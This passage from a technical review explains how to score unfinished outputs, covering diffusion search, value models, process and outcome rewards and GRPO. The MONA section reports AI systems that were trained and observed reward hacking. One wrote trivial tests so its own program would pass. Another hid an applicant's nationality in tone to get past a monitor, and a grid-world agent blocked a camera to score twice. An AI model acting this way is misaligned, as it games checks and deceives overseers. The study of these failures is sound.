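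For users who want one good image, a variant called Diffusion Tree Search picks the most promising branch at each point, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. In tests on image generation and text completion, it needed as little as a fifth of the computation to match best-of-N, which generates N independent outputs and keeps the best. It uses less computation because it returns to good branches, so the reduction should depend on having enough rollouts to learn which branches are good.

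*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a later comparison, which gave the search a budget of only about five finished images. On GenEval, with scores out of 100, the search reached 52.2 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 63.4 with the larger SDXL. Choosing the best of four images scored 53.9 and 63.0 and took slightly less computation. The search also runs largely in sequence because each selection uses the results of earlier rollouts, although it can process images at the same noise level together.

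### Finishing the image in a few large steps

Completing the image roughly takes less computation. Gourabathina and colleagues' method, TRAILMIX, denoises four candidates side by side over 100 steps and pauses after steps 10 and 80. At each pause, it copies every candidate and finishes the copy in a few large steps. It scores these rough images and, as in Feynman-Kac steering, uses the scores to resample the original candidates before continuing. It also adjusts the scores' influence for each prompt, and gives all candidates equal weight if the rough images already score well on average.

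Every denoising step takes two evaluations of the network, so the four candidates need 800 evaluations without previews. Eight-step previews at both pauses add 128. Completing each candidate once at full length would add 880, more than doubling the total. Gourabathina and colleagues varied the number of preview steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Preview steps | GenEval | RareBench | Network evaluations per prompt |
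|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4 | 57.0 | 816 |
| 2 | 53.5 | 56.7 | 832 |
| 4 | 54.8 | 61.1 | 864 |
| 8 | 56.3 | 61.4 | 928 |
| 16 | 55.6 | 58.9 | 1,056 |

All five versions called the judge 12 times per prompt. Choosing the best of eight finished images scored 56.3 on GenEval and took 1,600 evaluations. Eight-step previews matched that score with 42% fewer evaluations but needed four more calls to the judge, which could matter if the judge is a large model.

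The scores do not rise steadily with the number of preview steps. Two steps did slightly worse than one, and 16 did worse than eight on both benchmarks. More accurate previews shouldn't make the choice of candidates worse, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

A separate test gives cleaner evidence because it leaves out the resampling. Gourabathina and colleagues generated eight independent images for each prompt and ranked them partway through generation, using either one-step or eight-step previews. For prompts that produced both successes and failures, they measured what share of the successful images had ranked in the top four, where guessing would give 50%.

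After 10 of the 100 steps, eight-step previews ranked 62.2% of the GenEval images that eventually succeeded in the top four of eight, compared with 53.7% for one-step previews. On RareBench the figures were 54.9% and 51.6%, so early ranking remained poor for unusual subjects even with the longer preview. By step 80, both kinds of preview reached 66% to 68% on both benchmarks. Even perfect predictions could not reach 100% on this measure, because when six of a prompt's images succeed, only four of them can be in the top four. The judge that ranked the previews also differed from the one that decided success.

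A short preview is much closer to a real rollout than a one-step estimate is, but it can still be biased because it follows the wrong continuation policy. The real candidate will go through all of its remaining small steps, while the copy takes a few large ones, which may leave objects malformed or details missing. Gourabathina and colleagues note that only a preview drawn from the full process gives an unbiased estimate of a candidate's weight. The ranking would not change if large steps lowered every score equally, but if they spoil crowded scenes more than simple ones, the search will wrongly favour simple scenes.

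Another comparison suggests that this bias matters more than the randomness of a single preview. With 928 network evaluations, TRAILMIX can preview each candidate at each pause once with eight steps, twice with four steps or four times with two steps. These options scored 56.3, 53.3 and 54.6 on GenEval. Averaging several rough previews reduces the noise but keeps the errors they share.

### Reusing one set of finished images

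Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, avoid restarting from partial images altogether. They argue that running full rollouts at every denoising step takes too much computation to be practical. Their method, LiDAR, first generates about 50 rough images for the prompt from fresh noise and scores them. It then uses the same set to estimate the soft value of any noisy image x that comes up later:

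V̂(x) = (1/λ)·log(Σ wᵢ·exp(λ·rᵢ))

Here rᵢ is the score of rough image yᵢ, and the weight wᵢ is the probability that x is a noisy version of yᵢ rather than of another rough image. By Bayes' rule, wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − a·yᵢ‖²/(2σ²)), where a and σ are the image share and noise strength from Tweedie's formula. A noisy image therefore gets a high value when it lies near rough images that scored well. The formula for this value also gives the direction in which it rises, so LiDAR can steer without tracing a gradient back through the image model or the judge.

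SDXL took 42 seconds to generate four images without guidance, with an average GenEval score of 0.545 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best competing gradient method scored 0.570 in 272 seconds, and LiDAR scored 0.585 in 98 seconds. With fewer rough images, LiDAR matched the gradient method's best score 9.5 times as fast.

The evidence is mixed on whether LiDAR helps when the user wants only the best image. Kim and colleagues found that adding LiDAR to best-of-4 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised the average ImageReward score from 0.739 to 0.969. But they also used ImageReward, a model of human preferences, to guide the images and pick the best one. Gourabathina and colleagues ran LiDAR on SDXL, kept the best of four images and used GenEval as an independent check. LiDAR scored 59.5 out of 100, while plain best-of-4 scored 63.0 with half as many network evaluations. The two studies used different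 samplers and settings, which may account for part of the disagreement.

### Rare endings and actions that cannot be undone

Small samples usually miss rare endings. If a partial output has a 1% chance of ending a certain way, eight rollouts will all miss that ending 92% of the time, and it takes about 300 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Eight failures in a row do not show that a partial solution is hopeless, since a solution with a 31% chance of success would still fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time.

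Rollouts at least estimate the chance of a rare ending without bias. Enough of them would show which noisy image has a 5% chance of producing the hairy frog and which has 1%, but separating the two chances by two standard errors would take roughly 140 rollouts from each image. LiDAR is more limited because it can steer only towards what its rough images contain. If none of the 50 shows a hairy frog, their scores contain no information about how to reach one.

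Agents are hard to return to the midpoint of a task. Feeding an agent's text back in restores what the model has read and written, but not the files it has changed or the messages it has sent. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning environments can rarely be reset to an intermediate state. Gym, a widely used toolkit for building them, allows resets only to the beginning.

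Rollouts are easier to run safely for a coding agent that works inside a virtual machine, because engineers can copy the whole machine and run each rollout in its own copy. This is harder for an agent that books flights or writes to customers. If the agent is about to send an email, eight real rollouts could send eight emails, so an operator checking whether the next action will do damage would risk causing that damage. Running the rollouts against a simulated airline or customer avoids this, but the estimate is then unbiased only for the simulation.

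## Training a model to predict the final verdict

An operator who relies on rollouts has to generate new ones for every partial output. The operator can instead do the sampling in advance by finishing many outputs, recording how each one turned out, and training a network, called a value model, to predict the result from an unfinished output. In the earlier example of a ten-step solution, nine rollouts from the start of every step came to about 49,500 generated tokens. A value model can score all ten steps by reading the solution's 1,000 tokens once.

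A value model also avoids the blurred preview, because it predicts the reward without first producing an ending. It takes no actions, so an operator can use it on an agent that is about to send an email, which makes it well suited to monitoring agents. However, extra computation during judging does not correct its mistakes, because running the same network again gives the same number. With rollouts, extra computation does help, since a hundred give a better estimate than ten.

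### Copying the verdict back to every step

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Let the continuation policy produce many finished outputs, and give each one a reward R.
2. Cut each output at many points, for example after every token.
3. Label every piece with the final reward of the output it came from.
4. Train a network f to make the squared difference between its prediction and the label as small as possible.

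The labels look crude, since a flawless first line gets a 0 if the solution goes wrong in the last one. But the errors average out. Take any partial output s, and write V for its value, E[R | s]. Then:

E[(f − R)² | s] = (f − V)² + 2(f − V)·E[V − R | s] + E[(V − R)² | s]

The middle term is zero because R averages to V, and the last term does not contain f, so the best prediction is f = V.

Suppose three out of ten outputs that begin with s succeed. Predicting 0.3 gives an average squared error of 0.21, while predicting 0.5 gives 0.25 and predicting 0 gives 0.30. The network therefore minimizes its error by predicting the success rate, even though every label is 0 or 1.

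Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, derive the same result for a finite training set, where the best prediction for a partial solution is the share of sampled solutions starting with it that reached the right answer. This share is not much use for long openings, because almost every one occurs only once in the training set, so its share is 0 or 1. A useful value model therefore has to generalise from similar openings rather than memorise individual verdicts.

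### Learning from the next prediction

Bootstrapping replaces the final verdict with the network's own prediction one step later. It relies on the property that exact forecasts do not drift, so the value now equals the average value after the next step. For a language model, the training target for an unfinished text s is:

target(s) = Σ π(z | s)·f(s followed by z)

The sum runs over every possible next token z, and π(z | s) is the probability that the continuation policy writes it. For a finished text, the target is the actual reward. In each update, the training procedure holds the later predictions fixed and adjusts only the earlier one.

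The weak model completes the earlier two-lemma proof about 20% of the time. Under the basic recipe, the blank page gets the label 1 in a fifth of the runs and 0 in the rest, so the network needs many runs to learn the average. With bootstrapping, if the network already assigns 0.45 to a proof with one finished lemma and 0 to a failed attempt, the target for the blank page is 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0, or about 0.2, with no randomness. But errors in later predictions spread to earlier ones. If the network wrongly assigns 0.9 to the half-finished proof, the target for the blank page doubles to about 0.4.

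*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares training on outcome labels with bootstrapping. Its convergence proof for outcome labels assumes that the policy generated the training texts. Bootstrapping can also learn from texts from other sources, because its target averages over the policy's own next tokens. Computing that target requires access to the policy during training.

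When the reward was the length of the response, the model trained on outcome labels made much noisier predictions than the bootstrapped one. When the reward was for helpful and harmless answers, the two were almost equally accurate. They picked the response people preferred from a pair of finished responses 62.9% and 63.1% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the reward model that supplied their training signal. Both therefore lost more than a third of the reward model's advantage over guessing, even though the responses were complete. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this gap to noise in the training data.

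### From ranking answers to choosing words

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied the basic method to school mathematics. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a GPT-3 model and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict after every token whether the solution would reach the right answer.

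At test time, the verifier only ranked finished solutions, but training it to forecast after every token still helped. A verifier trained to predict only after the last token learned faster at first but soon began to overfit, and the token-level version overtook it. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that forecasting throughout the solution leads the verifier to judge the reasoning rather than memorise answers. They also found that a small verifier worked well with a large generator, which suggests that the verifier often relied on coarse cues. With the six-billion-parameter model, choosing from more solutions improved accuracy up to about 400 candidates and reduced it after that, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that fool the verifier.

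Earlier that year, Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, had used midway forecasts to control what a language model writes. They trained a small classifier on the openings of many texts, labelling each opening by whether the complete text had a desired property, such as formality. Bayes' rule then gives the next-token probabilities for a text that will end up with that property:

P(next token | text so far, property) ∝ P(next token | text so far) × P(property | text so far and next token)

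The language model supplies the first factor and the classifier the second. Suppose a translation system is choosing between three words:

| Next word | Model's probability | Chance of a formal ending | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gonna | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| will | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| shall | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The reweighting can prepare for a requirement several words ahead. In one test, the system had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. A rule-based checker of metre, rhyme and sentence ending passed 44% of the system's lines, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned for the task and none for the unguided GPT-2. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45% of the time, which reflects the checker's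 narrow rules more than the quality of the poetry. The guided lines were less fluent than GPT-2's usual text.

Yu and colleagues applied value models to whole reasoning steps, using them to score the partial solutions in a beam search. They tested this on the Game of 24, where the player combines four given numbers with arithmetic to make 24. One bad combination at the start can make 24 unreachable, so it helps to judge moves early. A seven-billion-parameter model solved 11% of the puzzles when it wrote a single solution, and 11.7% when it wrote 100 and took the most common answer. With a value model choosing among 20 candidates at each step, it solved 78.7%.

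Mudgal and colleagues used rewards that need not be 0 or 1. They multiply each token's probability by exp(λ·V), where V is the predicted value of the text with that token added and λ sets the strength of the guidance. At λ = 5, if one token's value is 0.2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's increases by a factor of about 2.7.

In a blockwise version, the language model writes K short continuations and the value model picks one. In the length experiment, choosing among six continuations at a time did about as well as generating 50 complete responses and keeping the longest. The blockwise version can also show each block to the user as soon as it is chosen, while best-of-50 has to wait for all the responses to finish. It did less well on helpfulness and harmlessness, where it improved on the unguided model but did not match best-of-K.

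A value model predicts how outputs will end when a particular policy finishes them, but its scores can still usefully rank continuations from a different policy. When Mudgal and colleagues attached their value model to other, larger language models without retraining it, the blockwise method performed about as well as best-of-K. A rule for stopping runs would also need the scores to be correct as probabilities for the new models, which this result doesn't show.

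### Reward models applied to fragments

Many developers already have a reward model trained to compare complete answers, and it is tempting to apply it directly to unfinished ones. ARGS, a method from 2024, does this at every token. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, explain why it may fail. The usual training loss for a pair of answers is:

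loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss involves only complete answers, so it doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished ones. A reward model could give every unfinished answer a score of 0 and still reach the lowest possible loss, in which case using it to guide generation would have no effect until the last token.

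That is a worst case, and some of what real networks learn from full answers does carry over to fragments. On summaries of Reddit posts, ARGS raised the average reward from −0.11 without guidance to 1.57. Rashid and colleagues did better with PARGS, which also trains the reward model on fragments. If people preferred one answer to another, PARGS treats the first ten words of the preferred answer as better than the first ten words of the rejected one, and does the same at other lengths. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two fragments' scores gives the chance that an answer with the first opening would be preferred to an answer with the second.

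PARGS scored 2.36 on the summaries, close to the 2.41 of a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. A separate reward model, trained on complete answers, gave these scores. On dialogue, PARGS beat ARGS by only 0.09, with standard errors of about 0.2, and both scored far below choosing the best of ten complete answers. The training pairs reflect how answers in the preference data ended, which may differ from how the current language model would end them.

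*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes the score of the best possible completion as the target instead. Its training method also requires a fragment's score to equal the highest score among its one-token extensions. This resembles bootstrapping, with a maximum in place of the average. In the proof example, a blank page has a value of about 0.2 for the weak model, but its best possible completion is worth 1. The higher number suits a search that can find and follow the best branch, but it greatly overestimates how well the weak model will do by itself.

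Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, keep the ordinary reward model and choose more carefully where to apply it. Language models are usually confident in the middle of a phrase and less certain about the first token of a new one. The method measures this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ π(z | s)·log π(z | s)

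When H exceeds a threshold, the method ends the current segment and the reward model scores everything written so far. If the score is too low, the language model rewrites that segment.

With a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, reward models judged texts cut at these points more accurately than texts cut at fixed lengths, and almost as accurately as complete responses. Their scores for texts cut at these points also correlated more strongly with their scores for the finished responses. Producing 100 responses this way took 76 minutes, compared with 235 minutes for choosing each response from 20 complete candidates and 239 minutes for scoring candidates at every token.

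Li and colleagues conclude that a reward model approximates the value function on such semantically complete segments. The evidence for this is indirect. Part of the correlation between the score of an opening and the score of the full response could arise because the response contains the opening. Li and colleagues also raise their acceptance threshold as the text grows, because longer openings tend to score higher. If these scores were exact values, they would not rise predictably while the same policy kept writing. A reward model may therefore rank segments of similar length well, while its raw score is still a biased forecast of the final score.

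### Joining an image generator to a judge

Training pairs are easier to make for images, because adding noise to a finished image turns it into a partial output. The noisy image is the input and the reward model's score for the clean original is the label, so no new images need to be generated. The earlier proof shows that the best fit is the average score of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. This average equals the value for a particular generator only if the generator reproduces the distribution of the training images.

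Choosing an architecture is harder, because reward models are trained on clean images while diffusion models are trained on noisy ones. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* introduces StitchVM, which joins the early layers of a diffusion model to the later layers of a reward model. To choose where to join them, the method tests many pairs of layers, fitting a linear map from the diffusion model's features for a noisy image to the reward model's features for the clean version. It joins the pair with the smallest error, then briefly trains the connecting layer and the reward model's part on noisy images. Building one value model for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes about 7 to 10 hours on a single GPU for 512 × 512 images, and 24 to 32 hours for 1024 × 1024 images.

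StitchVM stayed close to the original reward models up to moderate noise and declined gradually beyond that. For example, the original HPSv3, a reward model that contains a large language model, picked the preferred image 85.5% of the time on a set of image pairs ranked by people. The StitchVM version picked it 84.5% of the time at noise level 0.5, 80.9% at 0.75 and 75.7% at 0.9. Some decline is unavoidable because heavy noise hides much of the image. For reward models like HPSv3, StitchVM learns to reproduce the clean image's visual features rather than its score, so the proof no longer applies. If the network predicts average features, the language model may misjudge them, much as an ordinary judge misjudges a blurred preview.

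The speedups are large for methods that would otherwise have to trace gradients through a preview. For DPS, the steering method described earlier, the time per image fell from 54.2 to 14.7 seconds with an aesthetic reward (3.7 times faster) and from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds with a human-preference reward (3.2 times faster). Memory use roughly halved, and the targeted scores rose slightly.

StitchVM also accelerated DiffusionNFT, which trains an image model on the rewards of its own pictures. Training could stop generating each picture midway and use its predicted value in place of the final reward. This cut the total by a factor of 2.3, from 191.5 to 84.7 GPU-hours, with nearly identical results. The saving remains large even if the 84.7 GPU-hours leave out the time to build the value models.

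Scores that take little computation also allow a wider search. In Feynman-Kac steering, for each parallel candidate, the sampler can try several versions of the next denoising step and keep the one with the highest predicted value. Eight candidates with six versions each matched 14 ordinary candidates while using 33% less computation.

### Repairing value networks

Reinforcement learning with PPO trains a value network alongside the language model, and engineers usually throw it away afterwards. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept it and used it to guide a tree search. The task was to continue a negative prompt with positive text, or a positive prompt with negative text. The search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative text. Using the network to choose among 50 complete continuations helped little or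 not at all.

This seems to conflict with VinePPO's finding that PPO's value networks ranked next steps in mathematics little better than guessing. The tasks may explain the difference, since a few words often determine the sentiment of a sentence, while the effect of an algebraic step may not show until much later.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, found that the problem persists in newer models. They compared a PPO value network with 128 rollouts from each of nine points per solution, and checked how often the two agreed on whether the value rose or fell between neighbouring points. The two agreed 50.3% of the time at the first training checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, so training did not improve agreement. In one example, the model wrongly declared that an equation had only one solution. The rollouts' success rate fell by 0.99 at that step, while the network's prediction rose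 by 0.04.

Their repair changes how the network represents its forecast. An ordinary value network predicts a separate number for each partial text. Bayes' rule implies a simple relation between successive values if one expresses them as log-odds, logit V = log(V/(1 − V)):

logit V(after the token) − logit V(before it) = log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)]

Suppose a solution has even odds of being correct, and the next token is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones. The odds become three to one, and the value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. TPPO's network outputs one such change per token, adds up the changes so far and converts the total into a probability. It still learns only from final outcomes, using a cross-entropy loss. Like squared error, this loss is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true chance of success.

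On seven mathematics tests, TPPO raised the average score from PPO's 34.6% to 41.6% for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base. It also beat GRPO, a method without a value network, which scored 35.4% and 38.5% on the same two models. Training an ordinary value network with the new loss gave part of the improvement, and combining the changes gave more.

The forecasts improved much less than the scores. When Wang and colleagues trained different value networks on the same fixed language model, the ordinary version with the new loss predicted the direction of change correctly 50.7% of the time, and TPPO 52.7%. On the intervals where the rollouts showed a clearer change, the figures were 51.1% and 53.9%. As with VinePPO's nine rollouts, a small improvement in accuracy can be enough for training but not much use for judging a single step. TPPO's predictions remained better than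 PPO's but became less accurate towards the end of a solution, possibly because adding up changes carries each error into every later forecast.

### Low scores and proofs of failure

A low score from any of these models does not guarantee failure. Only a test that is sound for rejection, as Hariri and colleagues define the term, can do that. In the Game of 24, for example, suppose a player has reduced the four numbers to 1 and 5. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can turn these only into 6, 4, −4, 5 or 0.2, so no player can reach 24 from there, however many attempts they get. A value model might also score this position near zero, but it would do so because similar positions failed in its training data.

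Neither that data nor a run of failed rollouts can show whether success from a given position is impossible or just unlikely. The best-completion score comes closer to providing a sound test because its exact value would be zero only when no ending succeeds, though a network trained to estimate it can still be wrong.

Sound tests are available mainly for simple rules. Yang and Klein note that a poetry program can enforce metre and rhyme by never choosing a word that immediately breaks them. There is no such word-by-word test for formality or topic, because a text that starts casually may still become formal enough to pass. A sound test can also miss most failures, so a partial output it keeps may still be certain to fail.

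The two kinds of judgement are therefore useful for different decisions. A search can permanently delete partial outputs that fail a sound test and use a value model to decide which of the rest to continue first. Beam search also deletes those with low scores. Best-first search, which Hariri and colleagues also describe, always continues the partial output with the highest score but keeps the others. If the higher-scoring ones fail and computation remains, it can return to one that the value model underrated.

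## Judging each step as it stands, or waiting for the end

All the methods so far score a partial output by how it is likely to end. A simpler approach is to judge each step as it stands, the way a teacher marking a half-finished proof can check whether each line follows from the lines above it. Those lines can be sound even if the proof later fails. Some engineers distrust midway judgements and score only the finished output, at least when it is easy to check. Researchers call these two approaches process-based and outcome-based feedback. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where both are possible.

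### Marking the first mistake

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer, using GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right answer. Every step before the first major mistake was labeled "correct", and that step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect".

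This produced 9,856 step labels, which the researchers used to train a PRM. They also trained an ORM to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. A 70-billion-parameter language model then wrote 96 solutions to each test problem, and either a vote or a reward model chose among them.

| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
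|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The type of feedback barely affected how often the final answers were right, but learning from final answers alone seems to have produced more flawed reasoning behind those answers. In one solution, the model reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for flawed reasoning are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error, and 31.7% if one was enough.

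Although the ORM was trained on outcome labels, its predictions matched human step labels more often (85% of the time) than they matched outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer itself. They warn that this pattern may not hold outside mathematics, because wrong steps in other fields may be more likely to lead to a highly rated result.

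*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Annotators marked each step as positive, neutral (correct but making no progress) or negative, and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that had wrong answers, since these were sure to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In smaller experiments, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

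Their PRM estimates the probability pᵢ that step i is correct, and multiplies these probabilities to score a whole solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Multiplying the step probabilities penalises long solutions. If every step has a probability of 0.98, ten steps score 0.82 and twenty score 0.67. Using the lowest step probability instead removes the penalty, but it made little difference to the results.

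When the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had been trained on very different data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human annotators. Step labels again worked better than outcome labels.

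In both studies the reward models chose among finished solutions, so neither result shows that a PRM can judge a solution midway. When Uesato and colleagues instead chose the best candidate after every step, final-answer errors rose by one to two percentage points. A monitor would also lack the help the annotators had, which was a reference solution in the first study and the right answer in the second.

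### Disagreement about what makes a step correct

Suppose the third line of a solution contains an error, the fourth builds on it, and the fifth corrects it. Under the rules of Uesato and colleagues, all three lines are incorrect, even the correction. The grading prompt in *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking advanced mathematics, also fails any step that builds on an earlier error. Read literally, it fails the correction too, because it requires a correct step to be consistent with all previous steps. In *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers many subjects, a good step may correct an earlier mistake, and may even explore a wrong direction if the approach is logical.

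These differences matter for models that often backtrack, because a monitor trained on the strict labels could raise an alarm just as the model recovers from its mistake.

People must also decide how much text counts as one step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps splitting a proof until each step is a single minimal deduction. Every step starts as "open". The verifier may mark a step "verified" only if each statement the step relies on has a proof or a precise source, and "flawed" only if it can point to a specific error. It may not repair a step by substituting a different argument. Keeping "open" separate from "flawed" is useful for judging unfinished work, because an unconfirmed step is not a reason to abandon the proof.

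Soundness is harder to define outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that look up documents as they reason, where a step must be both logically valid and supported by the retrieved passages. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action is often unclear, so researchers estimate it from eventual outcomes, which requires the kind of forecast that judging steps was meant to avoid.

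The same work proposes checking steps with a program instead. Each basic operation has a declared input type and output type, and the program tests whether each step matches them. This requires no human labels or learned judge. However, the program checks only types, so a flight search that returns a properly formatted list for the wrong date could still pass.

### An overseer's foresight in place of the outcome

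A step can be sound and still be useless, so a trainer who rewards steps usually needs some idea of where they lead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take that idea from an overseer's judgement and keep the actual outcome out of it. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA reward an action differently:

ordinary: reward now + E[all later rewards]

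MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or even a lengthy research project, but it must not observe what the action led to.

Rewarding each step on its own is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where a system takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers did not want. Uesato and colleagues had already argued that rewarding single actions removes the incentive to tamper with later feedback. Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on a coding task. A language model first wrote tests for a program, and a judge scored whether the tests were correct but not how much they covered. The model then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests.

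Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests or 1.0 on the trivial ones. The totals are 1.5 and 1.9, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.9 either way, so trivial tests earn no more than thorough ones. In the experiment, ordinary training did produce trivial tests. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of high-quality tests.

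In another task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to decide whether to accept it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

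The researchers then replaced the overseer's approval with a rollout, in which a fixed model finished the task and the result became the reward for the first step. The hidden signal came back, because the model learned to write in a tone that influenced the fixed model's decisions. The rollouts predicted a flawed reward, so predicting it more accurately made training worse.

MONA therefore still uses a forecast, but the forecast is the overseer's opinion, and training never corrects it against the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues used a simple grid world to test how much errors in that opinion matter. The agent had to push one block into a hole in view of a camera, but could cheat by blocking the camera and scoring twice. The more noise the researchers added to the overseer's foresight, the further ahead the agent had to plan to do the task at all. Planning too far ahead brought back the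 cheating, but even with a lot of noise, the agent behaved well over some intermediate range of planning distances.

MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that just returns the expected test results. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

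### Rewarding only the finished answer

DeepSeek's researchers took nearly the opposite view in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what a model could discover, so they left the reasoning unsupervised. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems, using simple rules to check whether the final answer was right and whether the output had the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model also began to check its work and try alternative approaches, though neither habit was directly rewarded.

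The training algorithm was GRPO, which compares each output with others for the same question, as Flow-GRPO does with images:

credit = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of 16 solutions are right, then, leaving aside the format reward, every token in a right solution gets a credit of 1.73 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.58, so there is no need to determine which steps deserve the credit.

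The DeepSeek researchers tried process reward models (PRMs) and dropped them for three reasons. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. They also found it hard to tell whether a step was correct, because automatic labels could be unreliable and human labelling did not scale. Finally, models learn to exploit a PRM, and *VeriGate* (2026) gives the same reason for not relying on one as the main reward. The researchers still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches. They also abandoned a tree search guided by a value model, partly because they found a good value model hard to train.

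The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives no figures for its failed attempt to use a process reward model (PRM), and it says the failure does not prove the approach unworkable. The success of R1-Zero is stronger evidence, since it shows that a model can learn long and effective reasoning without anyone judging the steps.

Outcome rewards make the most sense when the user wants only the result. If a program passes a complete set of tests, it doesn't matter much how the model wrote it. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. In chip design, their example, engineers can measure a layout's power use and area directly, while judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

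A model learns little from outcome rewards when it rarely succeeds. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain no successes about 85% of the time. Every attempt then has the same reward as the group average, so none gets credit, even if one was nearly complete. A step-level reward could still distinguish the better attempts.

An outcome reward for a correct answer is the same whether the reasoning behind it was right or wrong. This matters in teaching, where the student needs the explanation, and in research, where the reader may need to check the argument. Outcome rewards also don't constrain how the reasoning is written. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek-R1's training included a reward for using one language consistently, even though it slightly lowered performance.

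They also found it difficult to extend outcome rewards to open-ended writing, where correctness is subjective. For this they used trained reward models, but only in the last 400 steps of the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. So even without PRMs, they still needed a learned judge for tasks without a checkable answer.

### Step-level credit inside GRPO

The two approaches are closer than they look. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO already gives step-level credit when outputs in a group begin with the same words. If n outputs share an opening, training adjusts the same token probabilities for all of them, so their credits add up:

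total credit for the opening = n × (average reward of those n outputs − group average) / standard deviation

The average reward of the n outputs that share an opening is a rollout estimate of that opening's value. GRPO therefore makes the same kind of estimate that VinePPO makes deliberately, but it relies on openings that outputs happen to share. The proof assumes one update per batch of outputs and a loss that weights all tokens equally.

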